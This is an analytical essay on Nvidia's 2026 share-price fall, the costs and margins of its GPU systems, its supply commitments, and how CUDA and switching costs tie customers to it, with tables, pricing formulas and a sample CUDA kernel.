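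The late filing may explain little of it either. AMD, which had no late filing, fell more than 8%, and an index of chip companies lost 6.4%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026). Investors were probably lowering their estimates of what AI companies will spend on chips. But they had not given up on AI entirely, because shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, rose more than 4% to a record.

### Profit forecasts rose while the price halved

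Analysts' forecasts provide a check on these interpretations. Dividing the share price by the forward P/E gives the profit per share that analysts expected for the following twelve months.

| Date | Share price | Forward P/E | Implied profit forecast per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October (early high) | $243.37 | about 17 | about $14.30 |
| 11 November (close) | about $174 | 12.1 | about $14.40 |
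| 20 November (close) | $125.53 | 8.2 | about $15.30 |

The ratios come from 金融界, Zaidi's *Nvidia's stock selloff* (2026) and Phillips's *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (2026). They may be based on slightly different forecasts, so the small rise in the last column is uncertain. But the forecasts clearly did not halve along with the price.

Investors must therefore have changed their view of later years, demanded a higher return or stopped trusting the forecasts. Analysts often revise their figures slowly after bad news, so investors would have had reason to distrust them. Phillips takes the November price to mean that investors think Nvidia's profit growth is nearly over. On his assumptions, an investor who bought at $125.53 would earn 10% a year if total profit grew by only 7.9% over five years and the shares then sold at 20 times earnings.

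### DeepSeek, January 2025

The autumn's events are too recent to know whether investors were right, but almost two years have passed since an earlier shock. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models of the time. DeepSeek had earlier put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at under $6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42, cutting its market value by about $590 billion.

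Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could build good models this cheaply. Bond yields also fell that day, so again a higher safe interest rate cannot have caused the drop. A fairly modest change in expectations would have been enough to cause it. Suppose Nvidia was worth $3.5 trillion if demand for its chips held up and $1 trillion if it didn't. Raising the probability of the bad outcome by 24 percentage points would cut the company's value by $600 billion.

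Nvidia's sales kept rising after the crash. They were $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before it, then $44.1 billion, $46.7 billion, $57.0 billion and $68.1 billion in the next four. By June 2025 the shares had regained their pre-crash price. Cheaper models may even have increased demand for chips, because more people can afford to use the models.

The sell-off may have been a mistake, but later sales growth doesn't prove it. A 24% chance of a bad outcome could have been a sound estimate even if that outcome didn't happen. Sales might also have grown faster without DeepSeek, and investors were pricing decades of profit, of which less than two years have passed.

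### How much of a share's movement comes from profit

Economists have tried to separate the two inputs statistically, using many companies over many years. Their starting point is that a share can return less than expected only if investors have lowered their forecasts of its future cash or raised the returns they require in future. In symbols,

unexpected return = cash-flow news − expected-return news

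Tuomo Vuolteenaho applied this to American companies from 1954 to 1996 in *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?* (2002). He first estimated how well a company's recent return, its profitability and the ratio of its book value to its market value predict its later returns. He then added up how much each year's new data changed the predicted returns for all future years, giving slightly less weight to distant years. This total was the expected-return news, and the rest of the unexpected return was cash-flow news. For example, if a share returned 10 points less than expected and predicted future returns rose by a total of 3 points, that rise explained 3 points of the shortfall and the cash-flow news was −7.

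For a typical company, news about future cash flows had more than twice the variance of news about expected returns. Changes in expected returns tended to affect many companies at once, while most cash-flow news was specific to one company and averaged out across a large portfolio. Huang's resignation and the SEC inquiry concerned one company, which supports reading them mainly as news about profit.

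The method counts whatever is left over as cash-flow news, so any error in predicting returns ends up there too. Chen and Zhao showed this in *Return Decomposition* (2009) by applying the method to American government bonds. Although the payments on these bonds are fixed, the method still attributed more of the variance to "cash-flow news" than to changes in the discount rate. Nvidia is also far from typical. It is so large, and so many other companies depend on the same AI spending, that the whole market often falls when Nvidia does.

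### The objection that swings like these show only sentiment

Robert Shiller's *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981) is the best-known challenge to the idea that share prices follow sensible forecasts of cash. Suppose P is today's price and P* is the present value of the dividends that companies later pay. If P is the best possible forecast of P*, then P* = P + error, and the error has no connection with P. The variances then add up:

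var(P*) = var(P) + var(error)

So prices should vary less than the value they forecast. Shiller calculated P* for the American market from 1871 onwards, using a constant discount rate, and found that actual prices varied five to thirteen times as much as they should have.

Marsh and Merton replied to Shiller in 1986 that managers deliberately keep dividends smooth, which makes the value calculated from later dividends look steadier than the businesses behind it. Other economists dropped his assumption of a constant discount rate, since investors may demand higher returns in frightening times. Shiller's test also concerns the whole market, where most news about individual companies cancels out. Jung and Shiller (2005) studied 49 American companies with records going back to 1926 and found that a high price relative to dividends tended to precede faster dividend growth at individual companies,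 but not for the market as a whole.

Sentiment still seems to explain part of the movement in Nvidia's share price that autumn. On 12 November investors valued Huang's departure at $600 billion and, a few hours later, at $180 billion. They probably learned nothing about Nvidia's future profit in those hours that would justify a $420 billion difference.

An investor who panics and sells usually expects the company to earn less profit, or fears that it might. Even if her expectation is badly founded, it still affects the price. The link between price and expected profit weakens only when people buy in the hope of reselling at a higher price, whatever the company earns. Price moves alone cannot show how many of Nvidia's shareholders do that.

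The cases show that ordinary interest rates did not cause the December fall or the DeepSeek sell-off. It is unclear whether investors expected less profit in the 2030s or wanted a higher return for risk, and analysts seldom publish the long-range forecasts that could settle this.

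## Why Nvidia can charge far more than its systems cost to make

Customers pay Nvidia about four times what its equipment costs to make, and nearly all of the profit that investors now doubt comes from that gap. Whether the profit can last depends on why customers pay so much and what could stop them.

### What the hardware costs and sells for

Nvidia's supply contracts are private, so outsiders have to estimate its costs part by part. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* does this for the B200, a GPU from the Blackwell generation, which came before Vera Rubin.

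| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Two processor chips | under $960 |
| Failed units, power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing (the remainder) | roughly $1,500 |
| Total | about $6,400 |

The processor chips do all the arithmetic but are among the cheaper parts. TSMC makes them on round silicon wafers 30 centimetres across, and Epoch AI puts the price of a wafer at $17,000. Each chip covers about 800 square millimetres, so only about 65 fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work, which is Epoch's central assumption, a working chip costs about $440 and the pair about $870.

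High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, so data travels only a few millimetres. Packaging joins the stacks and the processor chips into one unit. Some units fail testing after packaging, and their chips and memory cannot be recovered. Epoch assumes that between 65% and 95% pass. At 80%, one unit fails for every four that pass, which adds about $940 to the cost of each good unit.

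Jensen Huang once put the price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, then clarified that it would vary because Nvidia prefers to sell larger systems. Tom's Hardware, which reported this, also cites an estimate by an analyst at the bank Raymond James that the chip costs about $6,000 to build. Epoch's cost estimate is similar, though both probably rely on the same rumoured supplier prices. Epoch puts the gross margin on the chip at about 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000.

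Nvidia's overall margin is lower than 80% because most Blackwell revenue comes from boards and trays with many other components, on which its margin is probably lower. The estimate also predates much of this year's rise in memory prices. If memory cost twice as much, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make, and the margin at a price of $32,000 would drop to 69%.

Nvidia's own statements suggest that 72 Vera Rubin GPUs and the equipment around them would sell for roughly $8 million and cost Nvidia about $2.2 million. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), managers said the company could sell about $40 billion of equipment for each gigawatt of data centre, a gigawatt being roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. They also said that a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio, which OpenAI will use, could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. Together these figures give about $113,000 of sales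 per GPU. The cost estimate uses the gross margin Nvidia forecasts for next year, 72–73%. A rack on its own sells for less than $8 million, because that figure includes the network between racks and assumes that the customer buys every kind of equipment from Nvidia.

### The most a buyer will pay

Nvidia's production cost sets the lowest price it could accept, while the highest price it could charge depends on the customer's next-best alternative. A customer running AI models for users compares suppliers by cost per token, not by the price of a chip. Cost per token includes the building and electricity, which cost the customer about the same whichever supplier's machines it uses.

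Suppose, for illustration, that an Nvidia system sells for $40,000, and the building and power it needs over its life cost another $20,000. A rival's system needs the same building and power but produces only 60% as many tokens. To match Nvidia's cost per token, the rival's system must cost 60% as much in total, or $36,000. The building and power take $20,000 of that, so the rival can charge at most $16,000, which is 60% less than Nvidia's price.

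In symbols, if P is Nvidia's price, B the cost of building and power, and x the rival's output as a fraction of Nvidia's, the rival's matching price is

P′ = x(P + B) − B

With these numbers, a rival with a third of Nvidia's output would have to give its systems away. The result depends heavily on assuming that both systems draw the same power. If the rival's system needed only 60% of the power and space, its B would be $12,000 and the rival could charge $24,000, a 40% discount.

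Solving the equation for P gives the ceiling on Nvidia's price, (P′ + B)/x − B. If the rival's system costs $10,000 to make and the rival sells it at cost, Nvidia can charge at most $30,000. If the rival also raises its system's output from 60% to 80% of Nvidia's, the ceiling drops to $17,500. A rival can therefore greatly reduce Nvidia's margin without matching its performance, provided it has enough systems to sell and the customer's software runs on them.

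The proportions in the example are close to real ones. Huang said in August that a gigawatt of data centre now costs a total of about $60 billion, so Nvidia's $40 billion would leave about $20 billion for everything else. Five years ago the total was about $30 billion. Nvidia's part was $18 billion per gigawatt with Hopper and $25 billion with Blackwell, the next generation.

Some buyers will pay more per token for speed. Nvidia now offers an add-on rack with chips from Groq, a company whose chips generate text very quickly. Huang said the rack produces fewer tokens in total and that each costs more, so it suits services that can charge a high price for fast answers. He expects the vast majority of data centres to use Vera Rubin alone.

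### How 72 chips work as one

The output in the example comes from a whole system, and for large models it depends on how fast the chips can exchange data. A model with a trillion internal numbers, each stored in one byte, fills 1,000 gigabytes. It needs at least six B200s, and more in practice because every user's conversation also takes up memory.

To produce one token, the GPUs work through the model's layers in order. In each layer, every GPU multiplies its own part of the model's tables and then swaps partial results with the others, because the next layer needs all of them. A model with 60 layers that writes 50 tokens a second for a user goes through 3,000 of these rounds each second, so each round lasts about a third of a millisecond. The owner pays for the GPUs even while they wait for data. If waiting takes up a third of every round, the hardware produces a third fewer tokens than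 it would without waiting, and each token costs 50% more.

Many of the largest models make this harder because they consist of blocks called experts, spread across different GPUs, and only a few experts process each token. A token's data has to reach the GPUs that hold its experts. Those GPUs can change from one token to the next, so every GPU needs a fast path to every other.

Nvidia connects its GPUs with NVLink, which it introduced in 2016. NVLink lets a GPU read and write another GPU's memory without going through the server's general-purpose processor. Switch chips in the rack pass the traffic along, so any GPU can reach any other at full speed. The usual Hopper server linked eight GPUs this way. The Blackwell rack linked 72, with almost 14,000 gigabytes of fast memory between them, and each GPU could move 1.8 terabytes a second. Vera Rubin doubles that speed to 3.6 terabytes a second.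 Software still has to divide the work among the 72 GPUs, but they spend much less time waiting than they would over an ordinary network.

Training a large model takes far more GPUs than one rack holds. To connect racks, Nvidia relies on technology it acquired in 2020, when it bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment, for about $7 billion. Mellanox was the main supplier of InfiniBand, a type of network that many supercomputers use. InfiniBand adapters move data straight from one machine's memory to another's, and InfiniBand switches can add up numbers as they pass through. This suits training, in which the GPUs must repeatedly combine the adjustments each has calculated. Mellanox also made Ethernet switches, which became the basis of Nvidia's Spectrum-X products. Spectrum-X sales in the July quarter were 2.6 times those of a year earlier.

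After buying Mellanox, Nvidia could design the chip, the rack and the network to fit together, and charge for all of them. That appeals to customers who lack the engineers to assemble a system from parts. In the October quarter, Nvidia took in $47 billion from smaller cloud companies, governments and other businesses outside the hyperscalers, and $60 billion from the hyperscalers, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the November earnings call. Rivals complain that Nvidia uses its popular chips to sell its racks and networking equipment.

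Vera Rubin NVL72 is the third generation of these 72-GPU racks. Besides the faster NVLink, it has new GPUs and a new general-purpose processor, Vera, which Nvidia also sells separately. The first generation was hard to build, and Huang said Nvidia had to reinvent its supply chain and rework its software for it. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers had Vera Rubin running in about a month, half as long as the first racks took. Vera Rubin brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter on sale.

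Nvidia says that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the best Blackwell racks, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. The two claims cannot come from the same test. Cost per token is the cost of a megawatt of data centre divided by the tokens it produces, so for both claims to hold, a megawatt of Vera Rubin would have to cost 14% less than a megawatt of Blackwell. By Nvidia's own figures, the equipment for a megawatt of Vera Rubin costs customers 60% more. If the 30-fold gain is right and the rest of a data centre costs $20 billion per gigawatt for both systems, the cost per token falls by a factor of about 22.

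The gain in daily use is probably smaller, since companies usually choose the models and speeds that make a new product look best. MLPerf, a set of speed tests run by an industry consortium, provides a partial check. Vera Rubin had leading results in its first MLPerf preview, according to the November announcement that TechPowerUp reprints. But MLPerf measures speed, not prices, so its results can't confirm the claim about cost.

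Nvidia has also begun to sell the technology that links its chips to companies that design their own accelerators. Its NVLink Fusion programme lets the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek build custom chips that plug into Nvidia's racks. Nvidia then earns something even when the customer doesn't want its GPUs, though presumably much less than from a GPU sale.

### Scarce packaging and memory

The price ceiling assumes that a rival has systems to sell. At present every supplier is short of the same two things.

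One limit on Nvidia's competitors is the supply of advanced packaging. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places processor chips and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, because ordinary circuit boards can't carry enough connections between them. Epoch AI's cost estimate assumes that Nvidia takes 63–70% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which leaves about a third for AMD, Google, Amazon and everyone else. TSMC does not publish the split, so the range comes from press reports.

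The other is high-bandwidth memory, which only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make in large volumes. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent on parts for their AI chips. Memory's share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Total spending on parts rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The estimated shares could be off by several percentage points either way, but that error is too small to explain the rise in memory's share.

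Phones and laptops compete with AI chips for memory, because high-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory start out on the same production lines. Apple's gross margin fell from 50.1% to 47.9% in one quarter, and its finance chief said memory accounted for more than the whole drop after adjusting for tariff refunds. *Nvidia's $390 Billion Memory Stockpile Deepens Apple's Margin Crisis Through 2027* (Scott, 2026) reports these figures and cites forecasts that Micron's revenue will more than double in its fiscal 2027, after roughly tripling the year before. Memory makers are therefore collecting part of what AI customers spend, and some of it comes out of Nvidia's margin.

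A customer who can't get a rival's system compares Nvidia's price with what it would lose by having no system, so it will accept a much higher price. Rental prices suggest that many customers are in this position. According to 东方财富网's translation, Kress said in November that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper GPUs, two generations old, at up to twice the original price. They would be unlikely to do so if they could get Vera Rubin at close to its claimed cost per token.

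Nvidia doesn't appear to charge all it could. In August, customers' plans implied that its sales would double in fiscal 2028, but it had supplies for growth of only about 70%. It has since raised its growth forecast to 75%, which still leaves about an eighth of that demand unmet. Nvidia could raise prices until demand fell to match supply, but it says it charges customers the same prices and gives priority to those whose buildings and financing are ready. Part of the gain from scarcity therefore goes to cloud companies, which can rent out their GPUs for more. Nvidia may be protecting relationships it will need when supply catches up, which it does not expect before the end of fiscal 2028.

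### The $390 billion of supply commitments

To secure its share of the scarce parts, Nvidia signs contracts that oblige it to buy them, often years ahead.

| End of | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3bn |
| July 2026 | $279bn |
| October 2026 | $390bn |

The 2025 figure comes from the finance chief's commentary, carried by Boardroom Alpha. Over the year, commitments rose almost eightfold, while sales doubled. The July total came mainly from long-term contracts with the three memory makers, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026), a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap. Scott says most of the $111 billion that Nvidia added by October also came from such contracts. Some agreements run to the end of the decade.

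About $203 billion of the total falls in fiscal 2028. Nvidia's forecast implies sales of $742 billion that year, which would have a direct cost of about $204 billion at a gross margin of 72.5%. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because some of what Nvidia buys in one year goes into products it sells in the next. Still, Nvidia has apparently already contracted for roughly everything it needs to meet its forecast, which helps explain why it felt able to forecast a full year ahead for the first time.

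These contracts also keep supplies from rivals. New memory plants take years to build, so for now AMD and Google can't buy the memory that Nvidia has reserved. Even a rival with an excellent new design could make only as many chips as the remaining memory and packaging allowed. Few companies could match Nvidia's purchase commitments, because few earn $65 billion a quarter. But rivals aren't shut out completely, because other chip designers have their own supply contracts. Memory makers also have good reason to keep several large customers, since a single dominant buyer could later force their prices down.

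If demand drops, Nvidia still has to take the parts it has committed to buy. Suppose sales in fiscal 2028 came in 30% below forecast, at $519 billion, and Nvidia had to write off the supplies it couldn't use. Direct costs would stay at about $204 billion, so gross profit would fall 41%, from $538 billion to $315 billion, and the gross margin would be 61%. Without the commitments, costs would fall along with sales, and gross profit would fall only 30%.

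That is close to a worst case, because Nvidia could delay deliveries, use the parts a year later or sell them to someone else. But memory is scarce mainly because of AI. If AI spending collapsed, memory would become plentiful just as Nvidia was trying to sell its surplus. If Nvidia's contracts fix prices, rivals could then buy memory for less than Nvidia pays.

Unsold stock has cut Nvidia's gross margin before, on a smaller scale. Nvidia calculated that its margin in the April 2025 quarter would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0% without the charge for unsold H20 chips. In the summer of 2022, demand for gaming cards fell suddenly and the company took $1.3 billion in charges, mostly for excess stock. Its gross margin fell from 65.5% to 43.5% in one quarter.

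This time Nvidia has also guaranteed some of its customers' payments, and its commitments to suppliers and customers together come to $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). In a slump, it could owe money on both kinds of commitment at once.

### Gross margin since fiscal 2023

| Fiscal year | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 56.9% |
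| 2024 | 72.7% |
| 2025 | 75.0% |
| 2026 | 71.1% |
| 2027 (if it meets its forecast) | about 74% |
| 2028 (forecast) | 72–73% |

The low margin for fiscal 2023 includes the charges for excess stock. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, demand for data-centre GPUs far exceeded supply, and the margin rose by almost 16 points in a year. It dipped in fiscal 2026 because of the H20 charge and because the first Blackwell racks were expensive to make. The cost of those racks lowered the margin by about three points between late 2024 and the spring of 2025, even without the H20 charge. The margin was back at 75% by January 2026, as production became routine.

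In November 2025 Nvidia expected to keep its margin in the mid-70s through the following year, despite rising costs, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2026 Earnings Call* (2025). By August 2026 it no longer expected this. Kress said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast margins of 74% for the October quarter, 71–72% for the January quarter and 72–73% for fiscal 2028. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* called this the only blemish on the results. The October quarter's margin was 74.8%, above the forecast, and Nvidia left its later forecasts unchanged.

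This seemingly small fall in margin implies a sharp rise in costs. In the October quarter, equipment that sold for $100 cost $25.20 to make. At the same price and a margin of 71.5%, it would cost $28.50, or 13% more. If memory makes up half of Nvidia's direct costs and accounts for the whole increase, Nvidia's memory bill would have to rise by about a quarter. Nvidia can't pass that on immediately, because its price increases take effect only in the quarter that begins on 1 February 2027.

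If Nvidia added the extra $3.30 to the price, its gross profit on the sale would return to $74.80. The margin would be 72.4%, within the range Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028, because the same profit is a smaller share of a higher price. So a lower margin needn't mean that Nvidia earns less on each system. To get back to a 75% margin, it would have to raise prices by 14%.

Keeping its margin will be harder for Nvidia if memory prices keep rising, as it expects. If the cost of the same equipment reaches $32, passing on only the extra cost would leave a margin of 70%. To keep it at 72.5%, Nvidia would have to charge about $116. Customers will probably accept such increases while they can't get enough chips from any supplier. On the November call, Kress said she was confident about pricing but didn't rule out changing it if competition required.

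## How CUDA works and why it ties customers to Nvidia

A rival's chip limits what Nvidia can charge only if customers' software runs well on it. Most AI software runs through CUDA, which Nvidia provides for free but supports only on its own GPUs. Investors often name CUDA as the main reason to expect Nvidia's margins to last, so it matters which customers CUDA ties to Nvidia, and how strongly.

### One matrix multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

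The commonest operation in AI is multiplying two tables of numbers, or matrices. In PyTorch, the free framework in which most researchers build models, it takes one line:

```
C = A @ B
```

PyTorch labels each matrix with its number format and the device that holds it. If the device is "cuda", PyTorch reserves GPU memory for C and passes the job to code written for Nvidia's chips, even though that line doesn't mention Nvidia.

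That code calls a library from Nvidia. The cuBLAS library handles matrix multiplication, and cuDNN handles operations specific to neural networks, such as the convolutions that image models use to detect small patterns. cuBLAS contains many versions of the same multiplication and picks one to suit the size of the matrices, the number format and the model of GPU.

Each version is a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. Programmers write kernels mostly in an extended form of C++. Nvidia's compiler translates them first into PTX, an intermediate language that isn't specific to any one chip, and then into machine instructions for one generation of GPU.

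The driver, a program on the server that controls the GPU, copies the machine instructions to the chip and puts the job in a queue. If a program contains no machine instructions for a newer chip, the driver can translate the PTX when the program runs, so a kernel from 2020 can run on a GPU designed later. The GPU then divides the job among its processors, and PyTorch moves on to its next line without waiting for the result.

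A researcher who writes only the one-line version can leave Nvidia with little rewriting. PyTorch has matching code for AMD's GPUs and Google's chips, so she can change the label and run the same line. Leaving is much harder for a company that has written its own kernels, depends on a library that exists only for CUDA, or has engineers who can debug only with Nvidia's tools.

### What a kernel looks like

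This simple kernel multiplies two square matrices with n rows and n columns:

```
__global__ void matmul(const float* A, const float* B, float* C, int n)
{
    int id  = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    int row = id / n;
    int col = id % n;
    float sum = 0.0f;
    for (int k = 0; k < n; k++)
        sum += A[row * n + k] * B[k * n + col];
    C[id] = sum;
}
```

For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, a program starts it with this line:

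```
matmul<<<4096, 256>>>(A, B, C, 1024);
```

The numbers in the triple brackets specify 4,096 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread is one run of the function, and there are 1,048,576 of them, one for each number in C. They all execute the same lines, and each uses its block and thread numbers to work out which entry to calculate. Thread 5 of block 2 has the id 2 × 256 + 5 = 517, which means row 0, column 517. It multiplies row 0 of A by column 517 of B, pair by pair, and adds up the 1,024 products. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* uses the same numbering in an even simpler kernel, which adds two lists of 1,024 numbers with four blocks of 256 threads.

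Blocks exist because a GPU consists of many separate processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The H100, the main Hopper GPU, has 132 of them. Each block runs on a single multiprocessor and can't depend on another block's results, because the chip may start blocks in any order. This independence lets the same kernel run on a GPU with one multiprocessor or with thousands, according to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*. An H100 can work on about 1,000 of the 4,096 blocks at once. A smaller GPU works on fewer at a time, so it takes longer to reach the same answer.

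### Why tuned code slows down on another chip

Writing a kernel that gives the right answer is easier than making it fast. A kernel's speed depends mainly on which kind of memory it reads, and these vary enormously in size and speed. The categories below follow NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*, and the sizes are for an H100.

| Memory | Which threads can use it | Where it is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
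| Registers | One thread | In the multiprocessor | 256 KB per multiprocessor, split among its threads |
| Shared memory | The threads of one block | In the multiprocessor | Up to 256 KB per multiprocessor |
| Global memory | All threads | In the memory stacks beside the processor | 80 GB |

For each multiplication, the simple kernel reads two four-byte numbers from global memory. An H100 can multiply and add about 33 trillion pairs of these numbers a second, which would require about 270 terabytes of data a second. Its global memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, so if every read went there, the kernel would reach little more than 1% of the chip's speed. Small automatic caches improve the real speed, but it is still poor.

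A tuned kernel cuts the matrices into square tiles. It copies one tile of A and one of B into shared memory, multiplies them there, and keeps a running total for a tile of C. With tiles of b rows and columns, it reads 2b² numbers and does b³ multiplications, so each multiplication needs only 8/b bytes from global memory. With b at 128, the H100 needs 2.1 terabytes a second, which its memory can supply. With b at 64, it needs 4.2 terabytes a second, which is more than its memory can supply, so a fifth of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

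So 128 is a good choice for an H100. Three tiles of that size fill 192 KB of shared memory, and the H100 has 256 KB. AMD's MI300X has only 64 KB in each comparable unit, so a line-by-line translation of the kernel wouldn't start. A programmer could shrink the tiles to 64, but that would double the traffic to global memory, and she would probably have to reorganise the whole calculation around AMD's larger caches. Nvidia's chips also run threads in groups of 32, while the MI300X uses groups of 64. Code that relies on groups of 32 can run slowly on the MI300X or give wrong answers.

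Tuned code becomes outdated on Nvidia's own chips too, as new generations add features. According to course notes by AI-HPC, Nvidia added tensor cores, which are circuits built for matrix multiplication, in 2017, an eight-bit number format with Hopper in 2022 and a four-bit format with Blackwell in 2024. The simple kernel above uses none of these. On an H100, the tensor cores do about 15 times as many multiplications a second with 16-bit numbers as the ordinary circuits do with 32-bit ones.

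Nvidia's engineers rewrite cuBLAS and cuDNN for each new generation of chips, so customers who use only these libraries get the faster code without doing anything. Customers with their own kernels have to retune them, and soon will have to do so every year. Kerravala reports that Nvidia plans Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and another generation, Feynman, for 2028. This retuning weakens the tie to Nvidia a little, because a company that has to rework its kernels anyway can move to a rival's chip with only the extra work that the move requires.

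### From 2007 to millions of developers

Before CUDA, a scientist who wanted to calculate on a graphics chip had to write the problem as if it were a picture to be drawn, with the data stored as colours. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 and made it work on ordinary gaming cards, so a student could start with a card costing a few hundred dollars. For several years, CUDA brought Nvidia few customers outside scientific computing.

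The 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to recognise objects in photographs, changed that. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, whose five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards because it didn't fit in the memory of one. Krizhevsky wrote the GPU code for the network's convolutions himself, in CUDA.

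Few researchers could have done the same. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, which gave everyone fast kernels of this sort. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, the frameworks that came to dominate AI research, both used it from the start. Researchers could now use CUDA every day without knowing how to write a kernel.

By early 2025 Nvidia counted nearly six million developers using CUDA and its other tools, and it offered hundreds of libraries for fields from weather forecasting to gene sequencing. The number who write kernels is certainly far smaller. Nvidia still puts CUDA on cheap machines. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced a partnership with Microsoft on Windows PCs whose Nvidia chip runs all of CUDA. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers share most open AI models. It says it wants to make the platform more open, but as the owner it could also make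 sure that new models run best on its own chips.

### Switching costs and network effects

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) surveys two effects that can keep buyers with a product they chose earlier. A company faces a switching cost when it has spent money on kernels and training that it would have to spend again if it changed products. A network effect makes a product more useful to each user as more people choose it.

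*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) argues that switching costs and network effects both give sellers power over customers later, so firms compete for customers early with introductory offers and price wars. Nvidia's free software on cheap gaming cards fits this pattern, although nobody at the company in 2007 could have known how large the market would become.

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro gave network effects their standard mathematical form in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). In their model a buyer values a product at r, plus an amount v(y) that rises with the number of users y she expects it to have. Two incompatible products that are otherwise equal can both find buyers only if

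p₁ − v(y₁) = p₂ − v(y₂)

The product with more expected users can therefore charge v(y₁) − v(y₂) more. CUDA's network effect is mostly indirect. A drug company gains nothing directly when a bank buys Nvidia GPUs, but more owners lead to more libraries, more answered questions online and more engineers who already know CUDA.

Since y is an expectation, the extra price can disappear quickly if buyers start to believe that others are leaving. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones favour it. AMD and Google invest in software that lets AI code run on their chips, and Nvidia has no reason to help them.

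### How much a porting bill matters

The switching cost can be set against the price directly. Suppose a customer pays ΔP more for each Nvidia chip than for an equally useful amount of a rival's hardware. If moving its software would cost S, and it is buying n chips, staying is cheaper as long as

ΔP < S/n

Let S be $20 million, enough to pay 40 engineers $500,000 each for a year. The table uses a price of $30,000 per chip, close to the estimates for a B200.

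| Chips bought | Bill for the chips | Porting cost as share of the bill | Porting cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30m | 67% | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | $300m | 6.7% | $2,000 |
| 100,000 | $3bn | 0.67% | $200 |
| 1,000,000 | $30bn | 0.07% | $20 |

If leaving Nvidia saved a buyer $5,000 per chip but cost $20 million regardless of the number of chips, a buyer of 1,000 chips would save only $5 million, while a buyer of a million would save $5 billion. Switching would break even at 4,000 chips, a modest order in today's market.

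The porting cost also raises the highest price Nvidia can charge. In the earlier example, a rival selling at cost capped that price at $30,000 a system. Adding the porting cost per system, S/n, raises the cap to $50,000 for a buyer of 1,000 systems and to $30,020 for a buyer of a million.

Large companies have more software to move, but even if the biggest buyer had to spend $500 million, 25 times as much, that would be $500 a chip, or 1.7% of the price. The formula also understates the tie to Nvidia because some costs grow with the number of chips. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs its owner $500 a month. If the move left the new chips idle for three months, the owner would lose $1,500 on each, or $1.5 billion on a million chips, which is 75 times the cost of the engineers. A hyperscaler can avoid most of this loss by starting work on the software before the chips arrive, as long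 as the rival delivers test units early enough.

Nvidia may not be able to profit much from small buyers being locked in. It says it charges all its customers the same prices, and a price low enough to keep the largest customers is well below what a locked-in buyer of 1,000 chips would pay. Cloud companies that rent out GPUs are freer to charge such buyers more, so these companies probably get part of CUDA's value. Nvidia could still favour its big customers in other ways, such as through guarantees or early deliveries.

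### Which of Nvidia's sales CUDA protects

If lock-in is strong for small buyers and weak for the largest, its value to Nvidia depends on how much each group buys. The table below splits data-centre revenue between hyperscalers and everyone else. The latest figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automatic summary of Nvidia's filing, and the earlier ones come from Nvidia's quarterly results.

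| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other buyers | Other buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.9bn | $11.6bn | 52% |
| October 2025 | $35.1bn | $16.1bn | 31% |
| April 2026 | $43.1bn | $32.2bn | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7bn | $40.3bn | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1bn | $47.5bn | 44% |

CUDA may protect the 44% of sales that go to buyers other than hyperscalers and do little for the rest. Sales to those buyers nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers rose 71%, as one would expect if smaller customers had fewer alternatives. But governments and new cloud companies also had a lot of money for data centres this year, and they might have bought Nvidia's systems without any lock-in.

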